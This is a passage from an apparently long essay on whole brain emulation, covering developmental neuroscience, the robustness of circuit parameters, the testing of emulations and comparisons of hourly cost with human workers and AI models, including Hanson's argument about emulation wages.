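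In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) calls this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck" and concludes that the genome must contain rules for wiring a brain. A rule can be much shorter than the network it produces. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size.

The worm *C. elegans* has so few neurons that the bottleneck doesn't apply to it. Its genome holds about 200 million bits, and a table showing which of its 302 neurons connect to which needs fewer than 100,000. Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring, so a map of one is a fair guide to the others. Human genes don't specify most individual synapses, so wiring differs from person to person.

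Short rules can still produce skilled behaviour. Zador mentions colts, which walk within hours of birth, and deer mice, whose burrows differ greatly between species. A mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs the kind of burrow its biological parents dug.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tried to give an artificial network a similar head start. They alternated between training a network with about 600,000 adjustable numbers to recognise handwritten digits and training a much smaller network to act as its genome. The small network received the labels of two artificial neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. It had only about 2,000 adjustable numbers, but it generated a large network that recognised 94% of digits before any further training. Guessing would score 10%, and ordinary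 training reached 98%.

This was a 322-fold compression. At 1,038-fold, the score before training fell to 79%. The human genome would have to compress the brain's wiring about a millionfold, although learning can supply much of the detail. The artificial genome did not speed up learning in tests on photographs, where compressed networks started from a higher score but improved no faster than others. A network that inherited wiring for digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one with random wiring.

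In principle, a programmer could start from the same 750 megabytes and grow a brain in software. But a genome only works inside a living cell, so the program would have to simulate what happens physically in a pregnancy, from the chemistry of a fertilised egg to billions of cells dividing, moving and connecting. Nobody knows enough about development to write such a program, and it would need far more computing power than the neuron models that researchers run today.

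### What early experience adds

*A Critical Look at Critical Periods* (Gorzek and Trachtenberg, 2025) describes how genes and spontaneous activity build the first version of the visual cortex. Chemical gradients mark out the regions of the cortex, and molecules on cell surfaces guide growing fibres to their targets. Before an animal's eyes open, waves of activity in the retina refine the map these fibres form. Some later development depends on vision. On each side of the brain, responses to the opposite eye develop largely without visual experience, but responses to the eye on the same side require it.

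A critical period is a stretch of early life in which experience changes a circuit permanently. In the standard account, the critical period for vision in animals such as mice and kittens begins about a week after their eyes open. Gorzek and Trachtenberg argue that vision shapes the cortex from the start and that only the end of the period marks a real change. In both accounts, the period closes, and what the animal saw before then has lasting effects.

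Evidence from humans comes from children with dense cataracts, which block patterned vision until a surgeon removes them. In a comparison by Ellemberg and colleagues, described in *Plasticity of the Dorsal "Spatial" Stream in Visually Deprived Individuals*, children who had no patterned vision for the first three to eight months of life were later much worse at combining many small movements into one overall motion. Children who saw normally at first, then lost their vision for a time between the ages of 8 and 57 months, kept this ability. According to *An electrophysiological biomarker for the classification of cataract-reversal patients*, each extra week without vision in the first three or four months markedly reduces how sharply a child can see after surgery. A similar period of blindness might hardly affect an adult.

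Early visual deprivation damages some abilities but not others. *The size-weight illusion is unimpaired in individuals with a history of congenital visual deprivation* reports that people born with cataracts still experience the illusion that the smaller of two equally heavy objects weighs more. *Amblyopia in 2026*, a review of research on "lazy eye", concludes that plasticity declines gradually, with no sharp cutoff.

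A model of a newborn's brain would therefore need rules for learning and rules for how learning changes with age, which probably differ between brain regions. It would also need the right experience at the right time. If its virtual eyes were badly out of focus for the first simulated months, correcting them later might not repair its vision.

### Cells that regulate themselves

A neuron replaces its ion channels over days to weeks but can keep the same pattern of activity for years, as Mondal, Calabrese and Marder (2025), in *Relative timescale of channel voltage dependence and channel density regulation impacts assembly*, point out. Neurons seem to do this partly by monitoring the calcium inside them, which rises with activity. For a channel that makes the cell more active, the simplest rule of this kind is

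τ · dg/dt = C_target − C

Here g is the amount of the channel, C is the average calcium level, and τ sets how slowly the cell responds. If the neuron is too quiet, C is below its target and the cell adds channels until activity recovers. The rule keeps activity at a fixed level, and the number of channels changes to whatever that level requires.

Mondal and colleagues simulated a more elaborate version, with three calcium sensors that help distinguish bursts of spikes from steady firing. They gave a model neuron random amounts of each channel, and over some hours of simulated time it adjusted itself until it fired regular bursts. Different starting amounts led to different final mixtures of channels.

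Living circuits recover too. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, Stolting and Beer (2026) review experiments on the ganglion that controls the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. When researchers cut off the ganglion's inputs, its filtering rhythm stops, then returns over several days. The recovered circuits often have different channel levels than before.

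It is puzzling that this works, because each neuron monitors only its own activity, while the stomach needs the neurons to fire in the right order. Stolting and Beer built many three-neuron models that fired in the right order, then searched for self-regulation rules that would restore the order after a disturbance. They found such rules for some circuits, but no such rule was possible for others. Self-regulation succeeds if, among all the settings it can reach, the target activity occurs only when the order is right. If a wrong order produces the same average activity, the cells cannot detect the mistake.

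Self-regulation can also produce surprising results. *Ectopic sodium channel expression decreases excitability of Drosophila Kenyon cells* reports that adding sodium channels to certain neurons in living flies made them less excitable, although sodium channels start spikes.

Besides protecting an emulation from slow drift, self-regulation might save the builder some work by correcting settings that were only roughly right. But it is slow, and if an emulation ran about 100 times slower than real time, as the largest human-sized simulations do, a three-day recovery would take ten months.

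### Many settings work, but their average may not

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, tested how exact a circuit's settings have to be. They modelled the lobster's filtering rhythm with three neurons and seven synapses. Each neuron came in five or six versions with different channels, and each synapse had five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to override the receiving cell. The researchers simulated all 20,250,000 possible circuits.

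They then compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measures such as the length of a cycle and the duration of each neuron's burst. About 2.2% of the circuits (452,516) fell within the natural range on every measure. These successful circuits included every combination of neuron versions. Six of the seven synapses could have any of the tested strengths, but the seventh had to be weak, as it is in real lobsters. Some circuits had very similar rhythms even though their synapses and channels differed at least threefold.

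So the exact values may not matter, but they have to suit one another, since almost 98% of the combinations failed. If someone chose settings at random for a brain of only ten such circuits, the chance of all ten working would be about 3 in 10¹⁷. Prinz and colleagues add that the circuits might need more exact settings if they also had to work under various neuromodulators.

Modellers usually fill in unknown values by averaging measurements from several animals. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, showed how this can go wrong. They made 2,000 model neurons by choosing the amounts of five types of channel at random. Of these, 164 fired bursts of one spike each. But a model neuron built from the average values of those 164 fired three spikes per burst.

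| Model neuron | Sodium conductance (mS/cm²) | Potassium conductance (mS/cm²) | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 2 | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 3 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

To fire a second spike, a neuron needs enough potassium current to bring its voltage down after the first and enough sodium current to drive it up again. Nearly all the one-spike neurons had little of one or the other. Some had plenty of sodium current and others had plenty of potassium current, so their average had enough of both for a second spike. Averaging did give the right number of spikes for neurons that fired two or more per burst. But real neurons vary enough to make averaging risky. When Golowasch and colleagues measured the same identified neuron in 22 crabs, three of its potassium conductances varied three- to fourfold.

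A brain model that combined one person's synapses with another's channels and a third's receptors could therefore fail even if every measurement was correct. Copying one person reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a scan shows the size of each synapse but little about the channels. The builder would probably use channel averages for each cell type. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested 100 models of the same stomach circuit and found that channel errors disrupt the rhythm more easily than synapse errors do. If the same is true of the human cortex, channel settings would need to be more accurate than synapse settings, even though scans reveal less about them.

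Golowasch and colleagues recommend measuring several components in the same preparation, so that the values are compatible. An emulation could also fix some mismatches by itself, judging by the self-regulating model neurons. That might be enough to make it active and stable, but it would not necessarily preserve the person. Many settings can produce the stomach rhythm that every lobster shares, but a person's memories depend on which of their synapses are strong.

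### A copied adult or a newborn model

One route to human-level intelligence is to copy an adult who already has it. Even Tyler, in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, agrees that a copied brain has the advantage of already being trained. Tyler objects that brains mix hardware and software, so nobody can load a mind into a ready-made emulator like a program. That is a good reason to think the scan must be very thorough, because a poor one would lose the training.

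The other route is to model a newborn's brain and raise it. Its exact synapses matter less, because they hold few memories. But a human brain roughly triples in size after birth, so the program would have to grow new synapses, prune others and take the model through its critical periods. The model would also need people to talk to it, play with it and teach it for years, which is most of what raising a child involves. *Developmental Origins of Mental Health and Disorders* cites Harry Harlow's experiments on infant isolation in the 1950s and 1960s as early evidence that upbringing strongly affects later behaviour and relationships.

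| | Copied adult | Newborn model | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the settings | Scan of one person, plus general rules | Infant brain data, plus rules of development | Genome and living cells |
| Education | Comes with the scan | Years of upbringing | Years of upbringing |
| Body | A rough one might do | Needed throughout development | Its own |
| When builders learn whether it works | Perhaps within days or months | Only after years | Not applicable |

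Tyler notes that training can be very fast if the material is online or in a virtual world. This would help a newborn model learn reading and mathematics, provided its hardware could run faster than a brain, but it would help less with ordinary conversation. A model running ten times as fast as its parents would hear them speak at a tenth of normal speed, so its companions might have to be software too.

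Blending the wiring of many adults into a generic adult probably wouldn't be a good way to avoid childhood. Two people who know the same word presumably store it in different synapses, so blending would erase most of what the adults had learned. The blended brain would still need an education, but would have an adult's reduced plasticity. Taking all the wiring from one adult and only the general rules from others would make more sense, but the result would be an imperfect copy of that adult.

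### How much body a mind needs

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate virtual body, which gives the emulation enough of the right information to function and act, from a convincing one, which feels almost exactly like the original body. They think an early emulation needs only an adequate one.

An emulated brain would certainly need some sensory input, since healthy people in sensory isolation often start to see or hear things that are not there. An adult's motor skills fit one particular body, because the brain has learned how heavy the arms are and how long signals take to return from the hands. A copied pianist with standard virtual arms would probably play badly at first, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect new emulations to need time to get used to unfamiliar bodies.

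The body also affects the brain chemically. Low blood sugar can quickly confuse a person, and a long shortage of thyroid hormone slows thinking. The gut signals hunger and fullness through hormones and the vagus nerve. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that fairly simple models of nutrients and hormones could give an emulation a realistic response to eating.

People's minds can survive severe bodily losses. After a stroke left the French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby almost completely paralysed, he dictated a memoir by blinking one eyelid. Some people live without a stomach, and surgeons used to treat ulcers by cutting the vagus nerve. A cochlear implant uses about 20 electrodes to replace thousands of sensory cells in the inner ear, yet many users learn to follow speech with it. Some people also learn to control artificial hands.

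This evidence is encouraging for a copied adult, but it has limits. All of these people still had blood, hormones and at least some of their natural senses, and an emulation would have none of these unless someone modelled them. Most of them had also grown up with an intact body. Deaf children who receive cochlear implants early generally understand speech better than people born deaf who receive them as adults, so a newborn model would depend more on its virtual senses than a copied adult would. It might still manage without some of them. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, but she learned language through touch and earned a university degree with years of help from a devoted teacher.

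A virtual body would take little computing power compared with a detailed brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a body with 600 muscles, and several times that for convincing surroundings. The total is less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 0.3% of the 3.2 × 10¹⁷ needed to simulate a brain with five-compartment neurons and event-driven synapses. Some senses are harder to imitate, since realistic touch may require about a thousand updates a second and a plausible meal requires a detailed model of food in the mouth. But the imitation need not be exact, because people who are not paying attention can miss a 20% change in an object's length.

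### Testing for human-level ability

Sandberg and Bostrom's most practical test is whether an emulation can do every task in some ordinary human job. For an emulation of a particular person, they describe a personalised Turing test, in which people who know the original try to tell that person's answers from the emulation's.

Conversation alone is weak evidence, since a language model trained on the person's diary might pass too. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field has no standard way to evaluate emulations. They propose scales that measure, among other things, how well a model performs in situations unlike those used to build it, and whether it can learn over seconds, days or years.

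A good trial of general ability would therefore take months. The emulation could study a language the original person never knew, alongside a class of ordinary people. Examiners could test everyone after a week and again after six months, and see whether the emulation's scores fell within the normal range. This would test learning, lasting memory and stability.

To test whether the emulation is a copy of a particular person, researchers could ask that person several hundred private questions before the scan and again a month later. If the two sets of answers agreed 90% of the time, an emulation whose answers agreed with the person's 88% of the time would be doing about as well as anyone could expect. The builders must not see the answers, and the answers should not appear in the person's writings.

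An emulation could also behave normally despite having faults. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that circuits with different settings can look identical until something disturbs them. Examiners could keep the emulation awake for a night or give it a simulated sedative to see whether it reacts as people do. They should also repeat some tests after shuffling its synapses, as Shiu and colleagues did with their fly model, to confirm that its abilities depend on the wiring.

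Testing a newborn model would be much slower. The builders could compare its development with normal childhood milestones, but they might not discover a problem with its capacity for planning until its simulated adolescence.

### What small errors would do

The effect of errors depends on whether they are independent or shared. Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 equal inputs, and the model gets the strength of each one wrong by a random 20% or so. The errors mostly cancel, so the total is off by about 20% divided by the square root of 10,000, or 0.2%. If only 100 of the inputs are active at once, the total is off by about 2%.

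Errors do not cancel if they all go in the same direction, and feedback can magnify them. Suppose a group of neurons excites itself with strength w and receives a steady outside drive b. Its firing rate r settles where

r = w · r + b, so r = b / (1 − w)

If w is 0.9, the group fires at ten times b. If the builder overestimates every synapse by 5%, w becomes 0.945 and the group fires at about 18 times b. An overestimate of 12% pushes w above 1, and activity grows until something stops it, as in a seizure. Inhibitory neurons restrain runaway activity in a real brain, but an emulation might have errors in those too.

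*Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model of the Entire Protocerebral Bridge* tested how errors affect a model of a small fly circuit, in which a bump of activity can follow a moving object. The researchers added random errors of about 20% to the synapse strengths and sorted the resulting activity into 15 patterns. Two patterns had all the main features seen in real flies. In three, some neurons were almost silent, and in five, some had seizures. Moderate errors can therefore make a circuit fail completely, though the number of patterns does not show how often each one occurred.

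A first human emulation with badly matched settings would therefore be more likely to fall silent, have seizures or become delirious than to work normally with a slightly lower IQ. If self-regulation or adjustment by the builders corrected these problems, the remaining errors might be subtler, such as missing memories, a flat mood or trouble learning.

Genetic disorders show that self-regulation can't fix every fault. Most people with Dravet syndrome, a severe epilepsy that begins in infancy, have a fault in one of their two copies of a single sodium channel gene. They still have seizures, even though their cells have had since before birth to compensate. Yet many other genetic variants, such as the common one in the COMT gene, have little effect. Builders of an emulation would have to learn which of their errors were as serious as the sodium channel fault and which mattered little, probably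 by running many animal emulations first.

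## The cost of an hour of thought from an emulation and from a person

Even an emulation that thinks as well as a person might cost too much to use. One formula gives the price of an hour's thought from either:

cost per hour = F / H + r

F is the fixed cost of producing the thinker, H is the number of hours the thinker works, and r is the running cost per hour. For a person, F covers upbringing and schooling, and r is the wage. For an emulation, F covers research, scanning and model-building, and r is mostly the rent on computer chips.

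A wage depends on how scarce someone's skills are as well as on what they need to live. A senior professional in the United States might cost an employer $200 an hour, while someone who lives on $30,000 a year and works 2,000 hours needs only $15 an hour. An employer considering an emulation today would compare its hourly cost with the $200, but the $15 would matter if emulations became plentiful enough to push wages down.

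### Raising and schooling a person

The American loan marketplace LendingTree estimates that raising a child to 18 costs $303,418 in 2026, or $16,857 a year, according to CBS News' *Raising a child now costs over $300,000 in the U.S., study finds*. The estimate is for a couple earning about $100,000, subtracts tax breaks and leaves out college. Fortune (2026) reports that the cost rose 1.9% from the previous year and that childcare is the largest expense. The latest official figure comes from the US Department of Agriculture's *Expenditures on Children by Families*, which projected that parents would spend $233,610 on a child born in 2015. The department is now reviewing its methods.

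Neither figure includes what taxpayers spend on public schools. At about $15,000 a year for 13 years, schooling adds $195,000 and brings the total to just under $500,000. A 40-year career at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours, so upbringing and schooling cost about $6 per hour of work.

The estimate of $6 an hour is low. A $150,000 university education would add about $2 an hour. If parents also spend 20 hours a week on unpaid care for 18 years, and their time is worth $30 an hour, that adds another $7. Interest makes a bigger difference, because the spending comes decades before most of the work. At 3% a year, it raises the $6 to about $16. All of these together still come to less than $40 an hour, a fifth of the professional's wage. Most parents also want the child for its own sake, so it is a little odd to count the whole upbringing as a cost of the child's later work.

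### Spreading the cost of building an emulation

Schons's optimistic estimate for the first human emulation was tens of billions of dollars. If it cost $30 billion and a single copy worked for 80,000 hours, the fixed cost would be $375,000 an hour. With a thousand copies each working that long, it would fall to $375 an hour. Matching the $6 an hour for a person would take about 60,000 such copies.

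The supply of chips limits how quickly anyone could accumulate those hours. The 2026 memo on brain emulation and AI safety that priced the plasticity experiments uses a forecast that the world would have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. At the memo's central estimate of 20,000 H100s per emulation, all those chips could run 2,000 emulations. If the chips ran nothing but emulations for five years, the fixed cost would still be about $340 an hour.

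Scientists would need to work out the rules by which neurons behave only once, or nearly so, but the fixed cost of scanning recurs for every additional person. Emulating 50 different specialists would therefore cost far more than making 50 copies of one. The $30 billion may also leave out the computing needed to fit the model's settings to experimental data. Zanichelli and colleagues gave no estimate for this computing because they found that the amount needed varied too much.

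Even so, the running cost would soon exceed the $30 billion fixed cost. At current chip prices, that would take about 500,000 hours of emulation, which sixty copies would run in a year.

### Renting the chips

With event-driven updating, memory determines how many chips an emulation needs. The memo starts with about 5 petabytes for the synapses, including the variables for long-term plasticity. Storing some numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 cuts this to 3.5 petabytes. Deleting the weakest synapses reduces it to about 2 petabytes, which would fill the memory of 25,000 H100s, though the memo rounds this to 20,000. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, or 200 times the professional's wage.

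Nobody has tested how many synapses a detailed brain model can lose before its behaviour changes. Many weak synapses might matter together even if each matters little, and some might hold memories. If the weak synapses are kept, the emulation needs about 40,000 chips.

Chip prices have risen since the memo's $2 figure. One-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100's implied rental price at $2.95, a slightly different measure from the contract price. At $2.95, the emulation costs $59,000 an hour.

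Newer chips hold more data, so an emulation would need fewer of them. At November's prices this saves nothing:

| Chip | Memory | Rent per hour | Chips needed | Cost of an emulation per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | $2.95 | 20,000 | $59,000 |
| H200 | 141 GB | $6.88 | 11,300 | $78,000 |
| B200 | 192 GB | $9.52 | 8,300 | $79,000 |
| B300 | 288 GB | $10.85 | 5,600 | $60,000 |

These rents change a lot from week to week, and the H200's had just risen by 14.7%. But customers pay extra for the newer chips mostly because they are much faster at the dense arithmetic that AI models use, and a brain simulation can hardly take advantage of that speed.

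Owning a machine could be much cheaper than renting one. Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical price for a leading supercomputer, and El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough for three emulations of the size in the table. Spread over five years, $600 million is about $13,700 an hour. Thirty megawatts of electricity, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, adds $3,000. Each of the three emulations would then cost around $5,600 an hour, a tenth of the $59,000 rental figure. This estimate leaves out staff and buildings, and SemiAnalysis reports that memory chip prices have jumped, so a buyer today would probably pay more. Still, it suggests that a good part of the rental price comes from the current shortage of chips and may not last.

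### An hour of rent and an hour of thought

Renting the chips for an hour buys an hour of thought only if the emulation runs in real time. With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons. If each neuron has five compartments, a step of 0.1 milliseconds takes about 1.5 billion operations per chip. An H100 running at full speed and 16-bit precision would finish them in 11 microseconds. According to the memo, an emulation could run up to five times faster than a brain, which would cut the cost of an hour of thought from $59,000 to about $12,000.

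Real brain simulations, however, run far below their processors' peak speed. CerebroSim, a human-sized model run in Shenzhen, used about 1% of its processors' combined peak. At that efficiency, each step would take 1.1 milliseconds, so the emulation would run 11 times slower than a brain and an hour of thought would cost about $650,000. A simulation with detailed neurons should be somewhat more efficient than CerebroSim, because the chips would do more arithmetic for each number they fetch from memory. To run in real time, the emulation would need to reach a little over 11% of peak speed.

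Existing runs cost even more. The Fudan University model used 14,012 GPUs and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. At just $1 per GPU-hour, simulating an hour of brain activity would have cost between $0.9 million and $1.7 million, for a model with less than a third of the synapses and no ability to learn.

Sleep also raises the cost of an emulation's thought. The professional's employer pays only for hours at work, but the emulation's operator has to rent chips for its whole day. If an emulated brain needs eight hours of sleep for every 16 awake, as the original did, an hour of waking thought costs 50% more, or about $89,000. The operator could instead keep restarting the emulation from a saved, rested state, but each time it would forget everything it had learned since the save.

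### How far computing costs would have to fall

The number of halvings needed to bring an emulation's cost down to a person's is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between them. At $59,000 against $200, the ratio is 295, so the cost would have to halve about eight times. The table gives the same calculation for other versions of the model, all running in real time at $2.95 per H100:

| Version | What sets the number of chips | H100s | Cost per hour | Halvings to reach $200 |
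|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the weak synapses deleted | Memory size | 10,000 | $30,000 | 7 |
| Central estimate | Memory size | 20,000 | $59,000 | 8 |
| No synapses deleted | Memory size | 40,000 | $118,000 | 9 |
| 500 compartments per neuron | Arithmetic | 450,000 | $1.3 million | 13 |
| Every synapse updated at every step | Speed of reading memory | 9 million | $27 million | 17 |

Simplifying the neurons barely lowers the cost. Schons also arrives at 20,000 GPUs for a human brain made of the simplest possible neurons, because the synapses take up nearly as much memory either way. The arithmetic for such a brain, at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, would need only 15 to 150 H100s, which would rent for $44 to $440 an hour. The arithmetic would therefore already cost roughly what a professional charges, but storing the synapses would cost over a hundred times as much.

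At the other extreme, a model that tracked protein complexes throughout every cell would need about 48 halvings, based on Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁰ FLOP/s. If emulation requires that much detail, no foreseeable improvement in chips would make it affordable.

The time this would take depends on whether memory or arithmetic speed is the limiting resource. The memory of leading supercomputers grew 540-fold between the Earth Simulator and El Capitan, doubling about every 2.2 years. If memory per dollar kept improving at that rate, the cost of memory would halve eight times in about 18 years. Peak arithmetic speed has tripled every two years, so 13 halvings of its cost would take about 16 years. On these trends, giving each neuron a hundred times as many compartments would hardly delay the date. But both trends describe machines whose prices also changed, so they are only a rough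 guide to cost.

However, an H100 now costs over 70% more to rent than it did in October 2025, which cancels most of one halving. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand from AI companies. Anyone running emulations would have to compete with those companies for the same chips.

### Energy

A human brain uses about 20 watts, and a resting body, including the brain, uses about 100. An H100 GPU can draw 700 watts, so 20,000 of them can draw 14 megawatts, as much as 700,000 brains or 140,000 resting bodies. That much power would supply about 12,000 American homes.

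An emulation might need nearer 5 megawatts than 14, plus cooling, because chips that mostly hold data draw less than their maximum power. People also use far more energy than their bodies burn, for farming, heating, transport and other purposes. The average American accounts for roughly 10 kilowatts. At that rate, the full 14 megawatts would still support 1,400 Americans.

Electricity is a small part of the emulation's cost for now. Fourteen megawatt-hours at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour cost $1,400, or about 2% of the rent on the chips. But that is still seven times the professional's wage, so even if the chips were free, they would have to use about one-seventh as much electricity for the emulation to match the professional's cost.

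### Why copying a brain takes so much more energy than being one

A neuron computes through its own physics, without a separate calculation. When two synapses let current into the cell, the charges add up on its membrane. When the input stops, the voltage decays exponentially because the membrane leaks.

A digital machine has to calculate both. Even with event-driven updating, that takes about 100 operations for every spike that arrives at a synapse, and each operation switches thousands of transistors.

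If the brain's synapses handle 170 trillion spikes a second, its 20 watts come to about 0.12 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per spike at a synapse, even if we attribute all the brain's energy use to synapses. An H100 at full speed uses about 10 picojoules for a single operation, nearly 90 times as much, and the program needs a hundred operations per spike. The chip therefore uses about 9,000 times as much energy as the brain to handle each spike. The rest of the 700,000-fold gap, a factor of about 80, comes from simulating the neurons themselves and from powering thousands of chips mainly for their memory.

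Brains are also inefficient at imitating chips. A person imitating a chip with pencil and paper would take several seconds over one multiplication, and the chip does trillions in that time. Any machine is inefficient when it imitates one that works on different principles, so the size of the gap does not show that brains are better at thinking.

Engineers can reply that brains evolved under limits that don't apply to computers. Brains had to be made of cells, run on food and fit through a birth canal. Signals in nerve fibres travel at about 100 metres a second at most, while signals between chips travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Synapses are unreliable, so brains probably use many neurons where a few reliable parts would be enough. Much of the brain also controls the body, which a digital worker doesn't have.

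This is a good argument that some machine could think more cheaply than a brain, but it gives little reason to think an emulation could. An emulation copies everything, including redundant neurons and the circuits for breathing and balance. Engineers could remove whatever was unnecessary, but they would have to test each removal, and after enough removals the result would be a new design.

Distillation would train a smaller neural network to give the same outputs as the emulation. If Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is right and the network fitted in the memory of a few dozen chips, it might run for under $100 an hour. It would be a simulation rather than an emulation, because it would keep the behaviour but not the method that produced it.

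According to the memo, distillation should work better over seconds than over years. Capturing how someone reacts in the next few seconds takes many short runs of the emulation, which are affordable. Capturing how their beliefs and memories change over a year takes at least one run of a simulated year, and probably many. At $59,000 an hour, each of those year-long runs would cost $517 million. If the emulation were conscious, the trainers would also be putting a person through years of experience to produce training data.

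Neuromorphic hardware could recover part of the energy loss without giving up on emulation. Intel's Hala Point draws at most 2.6 kilowatts, so the roughly 1,300 systems needed to hold a human brain's synapses would draw about 3.5 megawatts, a quarter of what the H100s could use. Intel also rates the system as able to run its neurons 20 times faster than a brain. If 1,300 systems could maintain that speed while exchanging spikes, an hour of thought would take 170 kilowatt-hours, about as much energy as 9,000 brains use in an hour. They probably could not, because communication already causes trouble in existing runs. These chips also suit only simple neurons.

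Analogue chips could improve efficiency further. If a device stores a synapse's strength as an electrical conductance, the current through it equals the voltage times that strength, so the device's physics performs the multiplication, as in a neuron. But no two analogue devices behave identically, so strengths tuned on one chip may work badly on another. This is the trade-off in Hinton's idea of mortal computation, which Seth used. Hardware that approached the brain's efficiency might also make an emulation harder to copy, and the fixed cost per copy is low only if there are many copies.

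### Hanson's case for cheap emulations

Robin Hanson thinks an hour of thought could end up costing less from an emulation than from a person. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulations, he argues that emulations would become so cheap and numerous that wages would fall close to the cost of hardware.

The argument follows from the formula. Suppose running an emulation costs $10 an hour and the work it does sells for $200. Anyone with access to a suitable emulation can rent more hardware, start another copy and make $190 an hour. Others do the same, the supply of workers grows, and the price of their work drops. This continues as long as an extra copy brings in more than it costs, so the wage settles near

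w = r + F / H

With enough copies, F / H is tiny, so hardware costs account for nearly all of the wage. People who need $15 an hour to live could not compete with emulations that cost $10 an hour. In Hanson's scenario, the economy grows extremely fast, and ordinary humans live on investments or other income instead of wages.

This would not happen at $59,000 an hour, because each extra copy would lose money. As the cost fell, the effect would begin with the best-paid work and spread to lower-paid work. Going from $200 to $15 an hour takes fewer than four more halvings, or about eight years at the historical growth rate of supercomputer memory. We might see little sign of a problem for decades and then a large fall in wages within ten years.

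Hanson's conclusion depends on several assumptions. Hardware must keep getting cheaper until emulations cost less than people. The emulations must be good workers, and in his scenario they are, because most are copies of a few hundred unusually productive people. At least some of those people must agree to mass copying, and governments must allow it. Firms must compete freely, since a company that owned the only working emulation could limit the number of copies and keep prices high.

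Copies of one willing and talented person could fill a whole profession, so the assumption about consent is easier to meet than it looks. Governments are harder to predict. They could tax emulations, set a minimum wage for them or forbid copying them without permission, though a country that did so might lose business to countries without such policies.

A shortage of chips could also delay the fall in wages. If each copy made a profit of $190 an hour, demand for chips would rise, and so would the rent on them. At first most of the profit would go to chip owners, as seems to be happening in the current AI boom. Wages would fall to the old hardware cost only after factories had built enough new chips.

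Hanson also assumes that emulations will arrive before other kinds of AI can do most human jobs. This assumption is now the weakest part of the case, though it looked reasonable to many people in 2016.

### AI that does not copy the brain

AI models built without copying a brain already do much office work very cheaply. A 2,000-word memo takes about 3,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces. At $10 to $30 per million tokens, the memo costs 3 to 9 cents. A professional who took three hours to write it would cost $600, and an emulation of that professional would cost $177,000.

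The memo might be worse than the professional's. A model that reasons at length before answering could use a hundred times as many tokens, but the memo would still cost less than $10. Comparing hardware gives a smaller ratio. The 20,000 H100s that run one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each. If future models need 100 chips each, the same hardware could run 200 copies.

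The cost gap between emulations and AI models will probably grow. AI designers can choose an architecture and training method that suit their chips, and leave out anything that does not help with the task. An emulation has to keep the brain's design, so it gains mainly from better hardware and simulation software, and better hardware benefits AI models too. If AI did most of the research needed to build the first emulation, cheap AI labour would already exist before the emulation started work.

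Hanson's wage argument could still be right about the mechanism. Any software that did a job for less than a person could be copied until the price of the work fell near the cost of running the software. But emulations seem unlikely to be that software. Once AI had pushed the price of ordinary mental work down to a few dollars an hour, the cost of running an emulation would have to halve about five more times than it would to compete with a $200-an-hour professional.

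According to the 2026 memo, emulations are therefore useful only where the job requires a human, perhaps one particular human with their own memories, values and way of thinking. The clearest example is someone who hopes to live on after death, because no AI model or new employee could take their place. At November's prices, a year of continuous life as an emulation would cost about $517 million, enough to raise 1,700 children by LendingTree's estimate. A few people could afford that, but they could also wait, since a preserved brain costs little to store while computing gets cheaper.

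## What copying, speed and backup add, and what limits them

An emulation is a program and a file, so in principle its operator could duplicate it, run it at five times normal speed or restore it from last week's backup, none of which is possible with a grown child. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, surveys such abilities, and Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, imagines an economy based on them. Sotala concludes that copying helps only if there is enough hardware to run the copies, and that nearly all the other advantages depend on how easily someone can modify the mind.

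### Copying a trained adult

To copy an emulation, a computer reads its state (the wiring, synapse strengths and chemical levels at one moment) and writes it to another set of chips. Copying a model of about 2 petabytes takes 11 hours over one 400-gigabit network link, or 40 seconds over a thousand links. The copy starts with all the original's memories and skills, but the two diverge as they have different experiences.

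Suppose a country needs 1,000 people with a skill that takes 25 years from birth to acquire, including 18 years of ordinary growing up and schooling at the start.

| | Having children | Retraining adults | Copying one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until all 1,000 can start | Nearly 26 years | About 7 years | Hours, once one emulation works |
| Years of learning still needed | 25,000 | 7,000 | None, if the expert already exists |
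| What it takes | 1,000 families | 1,000 willing adults and their teachers | 20 million H100 chips |
| Result | 1,000 different people | 1,000 different people | 1,000 workers who start out identical |

Making about 1,000 copies of an emulation, instead of raising as many children, would save 25,000 years of learning. It would also save about $500 million, at just under $500,000 for each child's upbringing and schooling. But running the copies would take half of the AI chips that the world was expected to have by the end of 2026, and at November's prices, renting those chips would cost $500 million in under nine hours.

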